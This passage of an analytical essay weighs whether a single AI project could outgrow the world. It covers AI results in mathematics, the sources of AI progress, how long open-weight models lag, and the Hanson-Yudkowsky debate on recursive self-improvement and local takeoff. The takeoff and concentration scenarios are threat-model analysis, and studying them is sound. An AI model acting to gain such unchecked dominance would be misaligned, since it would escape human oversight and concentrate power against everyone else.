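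Other results of the year came from searching one field deeply. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others. Mathematicians had spent years looking for curves of high rank. In September, Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported that Claude had beaten the record in days. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. The searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits.

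OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models designed new proteins, a job that usually goes to specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, some of the designs bound to their target molecules. This is evidence of breadth more than of a new connection between fields. A model that can prove theorems and design proteins is not confined to one field, but the design task was a standard one within biology, and specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

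Together, these results make the fourth step hard to defend for any knowledge that people have written down. One model used the same technique on two very different problems, apparently without being told to, which is roughly the observation that was supposed to count against the step. The main reservation is that almost all the connections are within mathematics. A study that measured distance by journals would probably class many of them as near, and none joins mathematics to a field as distant as mine drainage.

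It is also hard to tell how often the models fail at distant connections. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians who responded in October, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 implies a failure rate of roughly nine in ten, but without a list of the failures, nobody outside the company can check whether those were the problems that needed ideas from more distant fields.

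Wilton and Nicholas Williams both raised a different objection, that people had supplied the questions. Mathematicians took decades or even centuries to develop the open problems, and deciding what is worth conjecturing is a large part of their work. This is true, but it doesn't clearly separate the AI results from macroinventions. Mine owners had complained about water in their mines long before Newcomen solved their problem with physics from outside mining.

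### Ideas that resemble one another

An agent that relies on one model could still have too few kinds of idea. Ghafouri thinks AI will at first make ideas more alike because of how developers build language models. Training to predict the next word favours common sequences over rare ones, and further training on human ratings favours whatever most raters like. He expects new connections between fields to come only later. For example, a group working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that its AI-designed compound shares a component with a cancer drug.

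In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write project ideas and to judge ideas without knowing which came from a model. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. However, when Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked the model for 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

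The same three researchers then tested whether the novel ideas were any good. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the model's ideas, including those for novelty, fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared. The model dated from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so the size of the gap is out of date. The experiment's design is still the right one, because rating ideas before they are carried out measures only how promising they seem. Neither study required ideas that connected distant fields.

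Sameness is a bigger problem for a single agent than for a whole economy, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, like the teams of biologists who all kept the lighting constant. But people also share blind spots. Physics World describes an Erdős problem on which mathematicians had worked for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's probabilistic formulation. A language model started somewhere else and produced a correct proof less than a page long. Independent researchers had tried less varied approaches than one would hope, so the model's blind spots should be compared with theirs. An agent could reduce its own blind spots by running several differently trained models, at some cost.

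### Answers that a computer can check

The results of 2026 are concentrated in mathematics partly because wrong answers there are easy to detect. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Rubinstein ran four such checks on all 175,187 files of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published the outcome the day after the announcement. Forty-two per cent of the October problems came with complete Lean proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but for the October result on the zeros the statement is only nine lines long.

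Attempts are also cheap enough that a high failure rate hardly matters. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for the computing that found all ten of the August solutions. For the October results, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, trying 4,000 problems to make progress on 372 cost about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372.

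Testing ideas is much harder in medicine. If a laboratory tested each entry on the computer's ranked list for Raynaud's in turn, in 17-week trials the size of the 1989 one, it would need 32,800 patients and more than 300 years to reach fish oil. A better model might move fish oil into the top ten, which would cut this to 320 patients and about three years. More reading could not replace the trials, though, and the result might be as unclear as the real one was.

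Protein design lies in between. About 11 per cent of OpenAI's designs bound to their targets, which is similar to the success rate in mathematics. Laboratories can test many proteins at once, so that rate is high enough to be useful. But showing that a protein binds to its target is only an early step towards showing that it cures a disease.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. These are scientists' impressions, and a backlog can also grow because experiments have slowed down for some other reason.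 The effect is not universal, since about a quarter reported smaller backlogs, and it presumably depends on what researchers have to do to test an idea.

This shifts the problem from knowledge to laboratories for an agent that hopes to outgrow everyone else. If it had better ideas than its rivals but no more laboratories or patients, many of those ideas would have to wait, unless it was also much better at choosing which to test.

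## Where advances in AI came from and how fast they spread

An AI company needs fewer laboratories than a drug company because it can test most of its ideas on computers. AI research is also where an intelligence explosion would have to begin. The field's recent history gives some idea of whether one company could have made the main advances alone, and how long it could have kept them to itself.

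### What came together in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The program, later known as AlexNet, had five guesses for each picture and missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning.

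AlexNet's design came from two distant fields, physiology and computing, which had been joined more than thirty years earlier. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a neural network on what physiologists had learned about vision in cats, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar one to read handwritten postcodes. University researchers, including Hinton, kept working on neural networks through long periods when most AI researchers had lost interest.

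The chips were first developed for video games. A graphics chip does the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of pixels at once, and training a neural network happens to need much the same arithmetic. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released software, intended mainly for scientists, that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each.

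Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started ImageNet, a collection of pictures, because she thought vision programs needed far more examples to learn from. Her group took the categories from a database of English words that psychologists had built, downloaded matching pictures from the internet, and paid thousands of people online to check them.

These ingredients had been expensive to produce, but combining them was cheap. Sales to gamers had funded the chips, and research grants had funded much of the rest. ImageNet was a deliberate project, while the chips were closer to what Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity, in which a search aimed at one problem solves another. Anyone could buy the chips, and researchers could use ImageNet's pictures for free. A large company could have combined them as easily as three people in Toronto did, and it would have depended just as much on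 other people's work.

Citation measures would probably miss how far apart these sources were. The AlexNet paper mostly cites work on vision and machine learning, because the chip designers' contribution reached Toronto as a product rather than a paper. The studies of atypical references may therefore undercount combinations of distant fields whenever researchers buy one field's contribution as a product.

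*AI Generations* (2025), a survey of the field's history, argues that algorithms were what limited AI in its early decades, and that deep learning could not have happened without that groundwork. The second point is clearly right. But LeCun's design was over twenty years old when AlexNet won. As with penicillin, the idea had been in print for years before anyone could make full use of it. The main things missing were fast chips and enough pictures, though AlexNet also used some newer tricks, such as switching off random units during training.

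### The transformer

The next large advance came from within AI research. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a translation program, so that it could look back at the most relevant words of the original sentence. Such programs then read text one word at a time. In 2017 eight researchers at Google kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading. Their design, the transformer, processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips well.

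The transformer combined closely related ideas from a single field, so it fits rather poorly with the claim that macroinventions join distant fields. Testing it took little computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, on one machine with eight chips. Google published the design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many. This fits Allen's account of invention well, since the idea cost little and most of the money went into development.

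### How much is computing power?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of spending from the effect of better methods. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to the equation

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + period + company + remainder

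The period term covers methods that everyone had by that date. The company term covers whatever one developer consistently does better than others, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

The computing power behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold in these data. According to the equation, that would raise a model's score from 20 per cent of answers right to about 82 per cent. Improvements in shared methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, which would raise the same model's score from 20 to 33 per cent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computing power. They found that proprietary techniques played a larger role in small models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But efficiency could also differ 40-fold between two models from the same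 company, so companies do not seem to apply their techniques very reliably.

Some of the progress that the equation attributes to computing power probably came from the transformer. The equation assumes that a tenfold increase in computing always yields the same improvement, and nearly all language models of those years were transformers. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how much less the same spending would have achieved with an older design.

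### A few large advances or many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word, and measured how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

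An advantage that grows with scale can look like a stream of new inventions. Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as the old one in small models, and its advantage doubles whenever developers use ten times as much computing. When they use 10,000 times as much, the same design is 160 times as efficient as the old one, without any further invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the size of models in 2023 and added the other improvements they had tested or found in the literature:

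| Change since 2012 | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. The transformer looks like the kind of large innovation that Hanson said would shift his view, followed by a long series of microinventions that each added little.

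However, the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million adjustable connections, and leading models had thousands of times more by 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across a roughly 100,000-fold range of computing power, so a small error in the slope would cause a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues found that the top two rows still make up most of the total if the difference in slopes is off by a quarter either way. Their total is well below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, and they suggest that better data might explain part of the gap.

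Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much newer training recipes and newer data improved models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved the models as much as a 3.7-fold increase in computing, while switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to pick the pages that help a model most.

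This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the two studies cover different periods. Developers had already switched to the transformer by 2019, so Patel and Han measured only what came afterwards. Both studies found that design changes since then have added fairly little efficiency. Patel and Han warn that their models were tiny and that large ones may be less sensitive to the quality of their training text. They also think that much of the design work served to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect.

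Better data came from many people patiently collecting and filtering it, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than the transformer is. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the progress, but sees signs that new methods have begun to matter more. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, though he adds that it started working partly because better data had already made models good enough to sometimes succeed.

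All these divisions depend on an uncertain total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, lists three well-known estimates in which the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. But Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, reviewed a wider set of estimates, whose error ranges span efficiency gains of 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, and Ho doubts that differences in the two models' design alone could explain so much.

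### Who invented the methods

Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements used in two leading models with published designs, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 it used. Meta had developed about four of its 24, going by where the inventors worked. At least 70 per cent of the listed methods in each model therefore came from outside the company.

Most of them came from other companies. Barnett classes 29 of the 36 as industrial and seven as academic. This probably understates universities' contribution, because he credits each improvement to the paper that introduced it and ignores earlier work. For example, he credits the transformer to Google, although attention did not originate there. Companies also tend to cite their own staff, which would make DeepSeek's share look larger than it was. The most serious gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google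 publish too little about their best models for anyone to make such a list for them, and they may invent more of what they use than DeepSeek does.

Discovering the improvements often took little computing. About half needed no more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight modern chips. These figures leave out failed experiments, so the true totals were higher. Among improvements that took a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, a typical one of these would need about 10²⁴ operations, more than GPT-3's training run, and few universities could afford that.

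So far, many people have been able to invent methods, but only a few could use them at full scale. If the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found, its publication helped the largest developers most. A small laboratory that trained models with 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only a factor of about 20 from all the improvements in their study, compared with a factor of thousands at the frontier. Publishing an idea can therefore widen the gap between companies, even though everyone is free to use it.

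The same dependence limits what better methods can do for a company that cannot get more chips. Economists usually model capability as the quality of the methods multiplied by the amount of computing power, so a company that made its methods 100 times as good and doubled its computing power would have 200 times the capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if methods and computing power were evenly matched at the start, the same company's capability would only double. The true effect is presumably somewhere in between.

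### How much an inventor keeps

The three people behind AlexNet formed a company with no products and sold it at auction to Google in 2013 for a reported $44 million. Nvidia, which had developed its chips for other purposes before AlexNet used them, was worth over $5 trillion by October 2025. The difference suggests that making a scarce product that everyone needs can pay far better than having the idea, although Nvidia's market value doesn't measure what it earned from any one invention.

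*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the economist William Nordhaus estimated the share of the benefit that innovators in general keep. He reasoned that faster productivity growth would mainly raise profits if companies kept most of the benefit of their innovations, and mainly lower prices if they kept little. He applied his model to American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, counting only profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year, and that this share then falls by a fifth each year as patents expire, rivals copy the innovations and better products appear.

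Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million a year to society. The innovator earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. After ten years it has earned $31 million out of $1 billion, or 3.1 per cent, and its share keeps falling because society goes on benefiting after the profits have almost gone. If later benefits count for 9 per cent less with each year of delay, the innovator's share over the innovation's whole life is about 2.2 per cent, which is Nordhaus's estimate.

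Nordhaus illustrated the result with the internet boom of the late 1990s. Investors added about $6 trillion to the value of technology companies in five years, which would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the benefit they created. By his estimates, the gain should have been about $400 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the work to separate industries and again found that innovators kept only a minuscule share of the benefit.

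The 2.2 per cent is an average, and the share varies widely. A drug company with a strong patent keeps far more than anyone who improves weather forecasts, because forecasters' knowledge is public. Profits also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to innovation, which makes a small share hard to measure precisely. The estimate covers thousands of competing companies, so it does not show what a company could keep if its rivals could not copy it, or if it used its inventions itself instead of selling them.

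A company that captures only a small share of the gains from its innovations can still outgrow its rivals. Most of the other 98 per cent goes to customers, who are scattered and don't use it to build a competing company. The innovator's lead depends on how much its competitors gain, which Nordhaus didn't measure separately.

AI companies also leave a lot of value to their users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the benefit consumers get from AI tools, beyond what they pay for them, rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026.

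### How long a lead lasts

How quickly competitors catch up is a better guide to what they gain. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, meaning customers can use them but not download them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models were behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the major open-weight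 releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not.

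Even those figures may understate the lag, because they count a closed model only from its release. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also doesn't show how a follower matched the leader's results. It might have copied the leader's method, found a different one, or used more computing.

A lead of three to ten months is a short time in which to capture the growth from AI. By Nordhaus's figures, an ordinary innovator still has 80 per cent of its initial share of the benefit after a year. But a few months can be valuable in a field that moves this fast, and the leaders have usually released something better by the time others catch up.

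### Learning from everyone and telling no one

A closed company can read everything its competitors publish while publishing nothing itself. Google published the transformer in 2017, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor how it had been trained, citing competition as one reason. Open-weight developers also withhold information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe, which matters if data accounts for as much progress as Patel and Han found.

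In the orchard example, an agent that kept its discoveries secret could still fall behind unless it learned what everyone else had found. A closed company learns what others publish, so it has all of the public knowledge plus secrets its competitors lack.

Secrets still spread when researchers change employers. Sutskever joined Google when it bought the Toronto company, then left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic, and by 2023 all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google. Californian law makes such moves easy, because courts there will not enforce a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor. A company that relied on an AI system to do research on its own might keep its secrets for longer, because the system could not leave for a competitor.

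Companies also reveal secrets when they release products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and hid most of the reasoning from users. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with R1, and DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method. Once competitors know that something works, they have a better idea of where to look, even if they learn nothing else. They can also train their own models on a released model's answers.

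Some advantages are harder to copy than methods. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed companies to gain from training their models directly on user feedback, which developers don't automatically receive if they only release their weights. Computing power is another such advantage, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. A company with far more chips than anyone else could therefore keep its lead even if all its methods were public.

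A company that takes most of its methods from outside depends on others continuing to publish, and they have less reason to publish if everyone copies the company's secrecy. The company could protect its own methods best by never releasing its strongest models, but it would then give up the revenue and feedback those models could bring in.

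## Can one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about secrecy and growth in 2008, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and some later restatements. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and change the world. They disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

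Growth is local if one project speeds ahead of everyone else, and global if the whole economy speeds up together. To explain the difference, Yudkowsky asks why the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people find more knowledge. Around 2013, China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by about 3. China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because almost no genes passed between the two species.

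Hanson accepted the point about chimpanzees but drew a different lesson from it. In his reading of history, growth has suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, latecomers got a larger share of the gains because innovations had become easier to copy. He conceded that three events are a small sample and called them a useful but weak guide.

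### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them repeatedly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to make its own tool builders more productive. It plans to reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

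The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

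Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is nothing like a bigger brain. Engelbart's tools made some work easier but didn't improve the minds that had to design the next tools. This is a fair objection to the comparison, and one team that ran out of money would be weak evidence anyway.

Hanson made his own fullest case in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compared Bostrom's scenario to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines forging an industry himself and waving it about in the city square. Intelligence, Hanson wrote, is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and a system that is good at a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate everyone else, a project would need much better versions of nearly all of these. He argued that improvements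 in software might well speed up further improvements, but they would do so outside the project too. A project that cut itself off would stop others from building on its work, but it would lose the revenue it needed to grow.

A reader commented on the post that large changes often need only a new question, not new modules. The shipping container, for example, reorganised trade around a metal box. This is close to Mokyr's idea of a macroinvention. But the container was useful only once ports had cranes for it and ships had room for it, and other shipping lines could buy containers too.

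Hanson's argument depends on how much a few deep insights can achieve. In 2008 he imagined twenty such insights in a row, each doubling an AI's effectiveness and helping it find the next. Together they would make the AI about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. If it started equal to one person, it would need about 33 doublings to match ten billion people. This is a strong argument against a machine in a basement outgrowing the rest of the world, which is the case the two men had in mind. It is a much weaker argument against a company doing so if it already runs huge numbers of copies of a capable model.

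### Just below one and just above it

Yudkowsky began by observing that one discovery can make others easier. Farming tied people to one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Some insights, such as calculus, make many problems solvable at once. Throughout, the human brain stayed much the same. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would be something new, because the mind making the discoveries would improve too.

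A loop of this kind can still level off. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, run on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and it uses the extra speed to find further savings. The second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8 per cent. The total never passes 25 per cent, because each gain leads to another only a fifth its size.

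He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. If *k* is 0.9994, a thousand splits dwindle to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later. Adding one more layer of uranium, or pulling a control rod out another twelve inches, could be enough to move a reactor from the first case to the second.

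If AI research has a similar threshold, years of steady progress may give little warning of what happens once it is crossed. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes three possibilities. Returns could fall so fast that improvement stops, much as the compiler's does. They could stay slightly above one, as they seem to in the world economy, and give faster but still gradual growth. Or they could be well above one and produce an explosion.

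The report also includes a detail that supports his critics. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, as fragments of the split atoms broke down further. Without these late neutrons, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they allowed. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software could be like that faster reaction. One that has to wait for chip factories or clinical trials is more like Fermi's reactor, and the backlog of untested ideas that scientists reported in 2026 suggests that much of science is too.

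Yudkowsky warned against taking the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction too literally, since a program cannot make the same improvement to itself twice and has to keep inventing new ones. The comparison also doesn't address his main disagreement with Hanson, which was whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. A chain reaction needs the whole pile, and no single brick of uranium outgrows the others. AI research could likewise pass its threshold worldwide, with thousands of laboratories building on one another's work, and the growth would then be explosive and global.

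### An economy inside one mind

Yudkowsky argued that fast growth could also be local, because an AI could do internally what an economy does by trade. The human brain has specialised parts that pass their results to one another, and nearly everything people do depends on many of them. So he didn't expect an AI to match people at, say, biological research and nothing else, any more than he would expect an economy to be able to make toasters but not light bulbs.

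He also expected AIs to find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 each research group built its programs in its own way, and hardly anybody moved knowledge from one program to another. An AI could easily change its own code, but selling the change to a differently built AI would be hard. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them and compound. Hanson, however, expected successful AIs to become more alike and share standards, and he thought they would improve mainly by accumulating content, with overall design playing a minor part.

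Yudkowsky has been more accurate than Hanson about breadth, since the leading systems of 2026 are general models that prove theorems, write software and design proteins. Hanson has been more accurate about sharing. Nearly all the leading language models are transformers, and much of their progress has come from better training text, which is part of what Hanson meant by content. By 2013 Yudkowsky had already moved partly towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing methods, and he wrote that this had helped persuade him that shared growth was "not completely unthinkable".

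AIs could share improvements with one another and still leave people out. Yudkowsky pointed out that they might do this for years without being able to install any of the improvements in a human brain. Growth shared across AI systems could then still be local from a human point of view.

### One large innovator and many small ones

Much of the disagreement is about whether one large innovator produces more ideas than many small ones of the same total size. Suppose the number of ideas an innovator produces is proportional to its size raised to the power β. If β is 1, splitting the innovator into ten equal parts doesn't change the total number of ideas. If β is 1.1, the ten parts together produce 21 per cent fewer ideas than the whole did, and if β is 0.9, they produce 26 per cent more.

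Yudkowsky's comparisons suggest a β above 1. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they had learned, an ability that brings little benefit until a species is good enough at it and a great deal afterwards. If he is right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects shared learning more than brain size.

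After Hanson recommended Weitzman's model of growth, Yudkowsky objected in the debate that its elaborate counting of combinations doesn't affect the results, which depend only on the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them. He added that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the claim that really good ideas are in unlimited supply. His objection fits the count of pairs, which showed that a large stock of ideas is of little use to an agent without the money to test them or some skill in choosing among them.

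Skill in choosing which ideas to combine gives a large project a clearer advantage, because pooled knowledge is worth more to a team that can predict which combinations will work. Shared blind spots reduce this advantage, particularly in a project that relies on copies of one model.

Ten times as many laboratories can run roughly ten times as many tests, whoever owns them, so testing by itself gives a β of about 1. Breadth may give large organisations less of an advantage than it used to. Joining distant fields once meant hiring experts from each, which favoured large organisations, but a small one can now rent a model trained on the literature of every field.

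The value of secrecy, however, depends heavily on a project's size. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and everyone publishes except one agent, which reads everyone else's work. If the agent produces one of the 100 ideas, it has 100 and everyone else has 99. If it produces ten, it has 11 per cent more ideas than the others. If it produces half, it has twice as many, even with a β of exactly 1. Hanson's doubts about a small project are therefore much harder to apply to a very large one, as long as the others keep publishing.

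### Forecasts of shared and concentrated growth

Most economists who forecast the effects of AI expect broad and fairly modest gains. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) discusses a study by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and two colleagues, who estimate that AI will add about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in the United States. They calculated this from how much AI helps with particular tasks, how many such tasks each industry has, and how many firms are likely to adopt AI. After ten years the American economy would be about 13 per cent larger than without AI. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a forecast of just under 1.5 percentage points a year, which also assumes that businesses adopt AI widely.

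The design of these forecasts almost guarantees that the growth is global, since it comes from many firms using the same tools. We can learn little from them about an AI that does research, because they start from the tasks AI already helps with.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts instead from the growth of research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the amount needed for the same work falls to about a tenth. If that continued until AI did as much research as people do, Forethought expects that a century of technological progress would follow in less than a decade. Progress would be slower in fields with expensive or slow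 experiments, such as drug development.

If AI research effort grew 25-fold in the year after it matched human research effort, total effort would grow about 13-fold, since the human half would hardly change. If researchers duplicated one another's work so much that progress rose only with the square root of effort, progress would speed up about 3.6-fold, which would still be extraordinary. These figures cover the whole world's AI. The paper treats the concentration of AI in a few hands as a separate danger, and one of its proposals is to spread data centres and chip supplies across several democracies.

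Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, also for Forethought, considers how growth could become local without a war. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a person can.) Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but if growth keeps accelerating, the leader's relative advantage grows. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If each doubles its output every four years, the leader is always 19 per cent larger. Now suppose the first doubling takes four years, the next two years, the next one year, and so on. The leader again starts out 19 per cent larger, but after seven years it is twice the follower's size, and nine months later it is nearly five times as large, even though the follower is still only a year behind.

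Davidson concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. If its companies sold AI to foreign customers, those customers could use it to copy the leader's other technology. The leader's advantage might also hardly grow if, as everything sped up, the follower went from being a year behind to a few weeks behind. A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that the gap would widen instead, because once AIs did the research, no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter still thought the leader would need a substantial head start, and that the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking it or cutting off its trade.

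Some countries have outgrown the rest before. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of others, and describes the administration's plans for American dominance. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today. A difference in growth of only about 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to widen the gap that much over two centuries. British methods were not secret for most of that time, so a lead can widen even when others are free to learn the leader's methods. But Britain's economy was made up of thousands of competing firms, and other countries later overtook it.

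### What a laboratory cannot learn indoors

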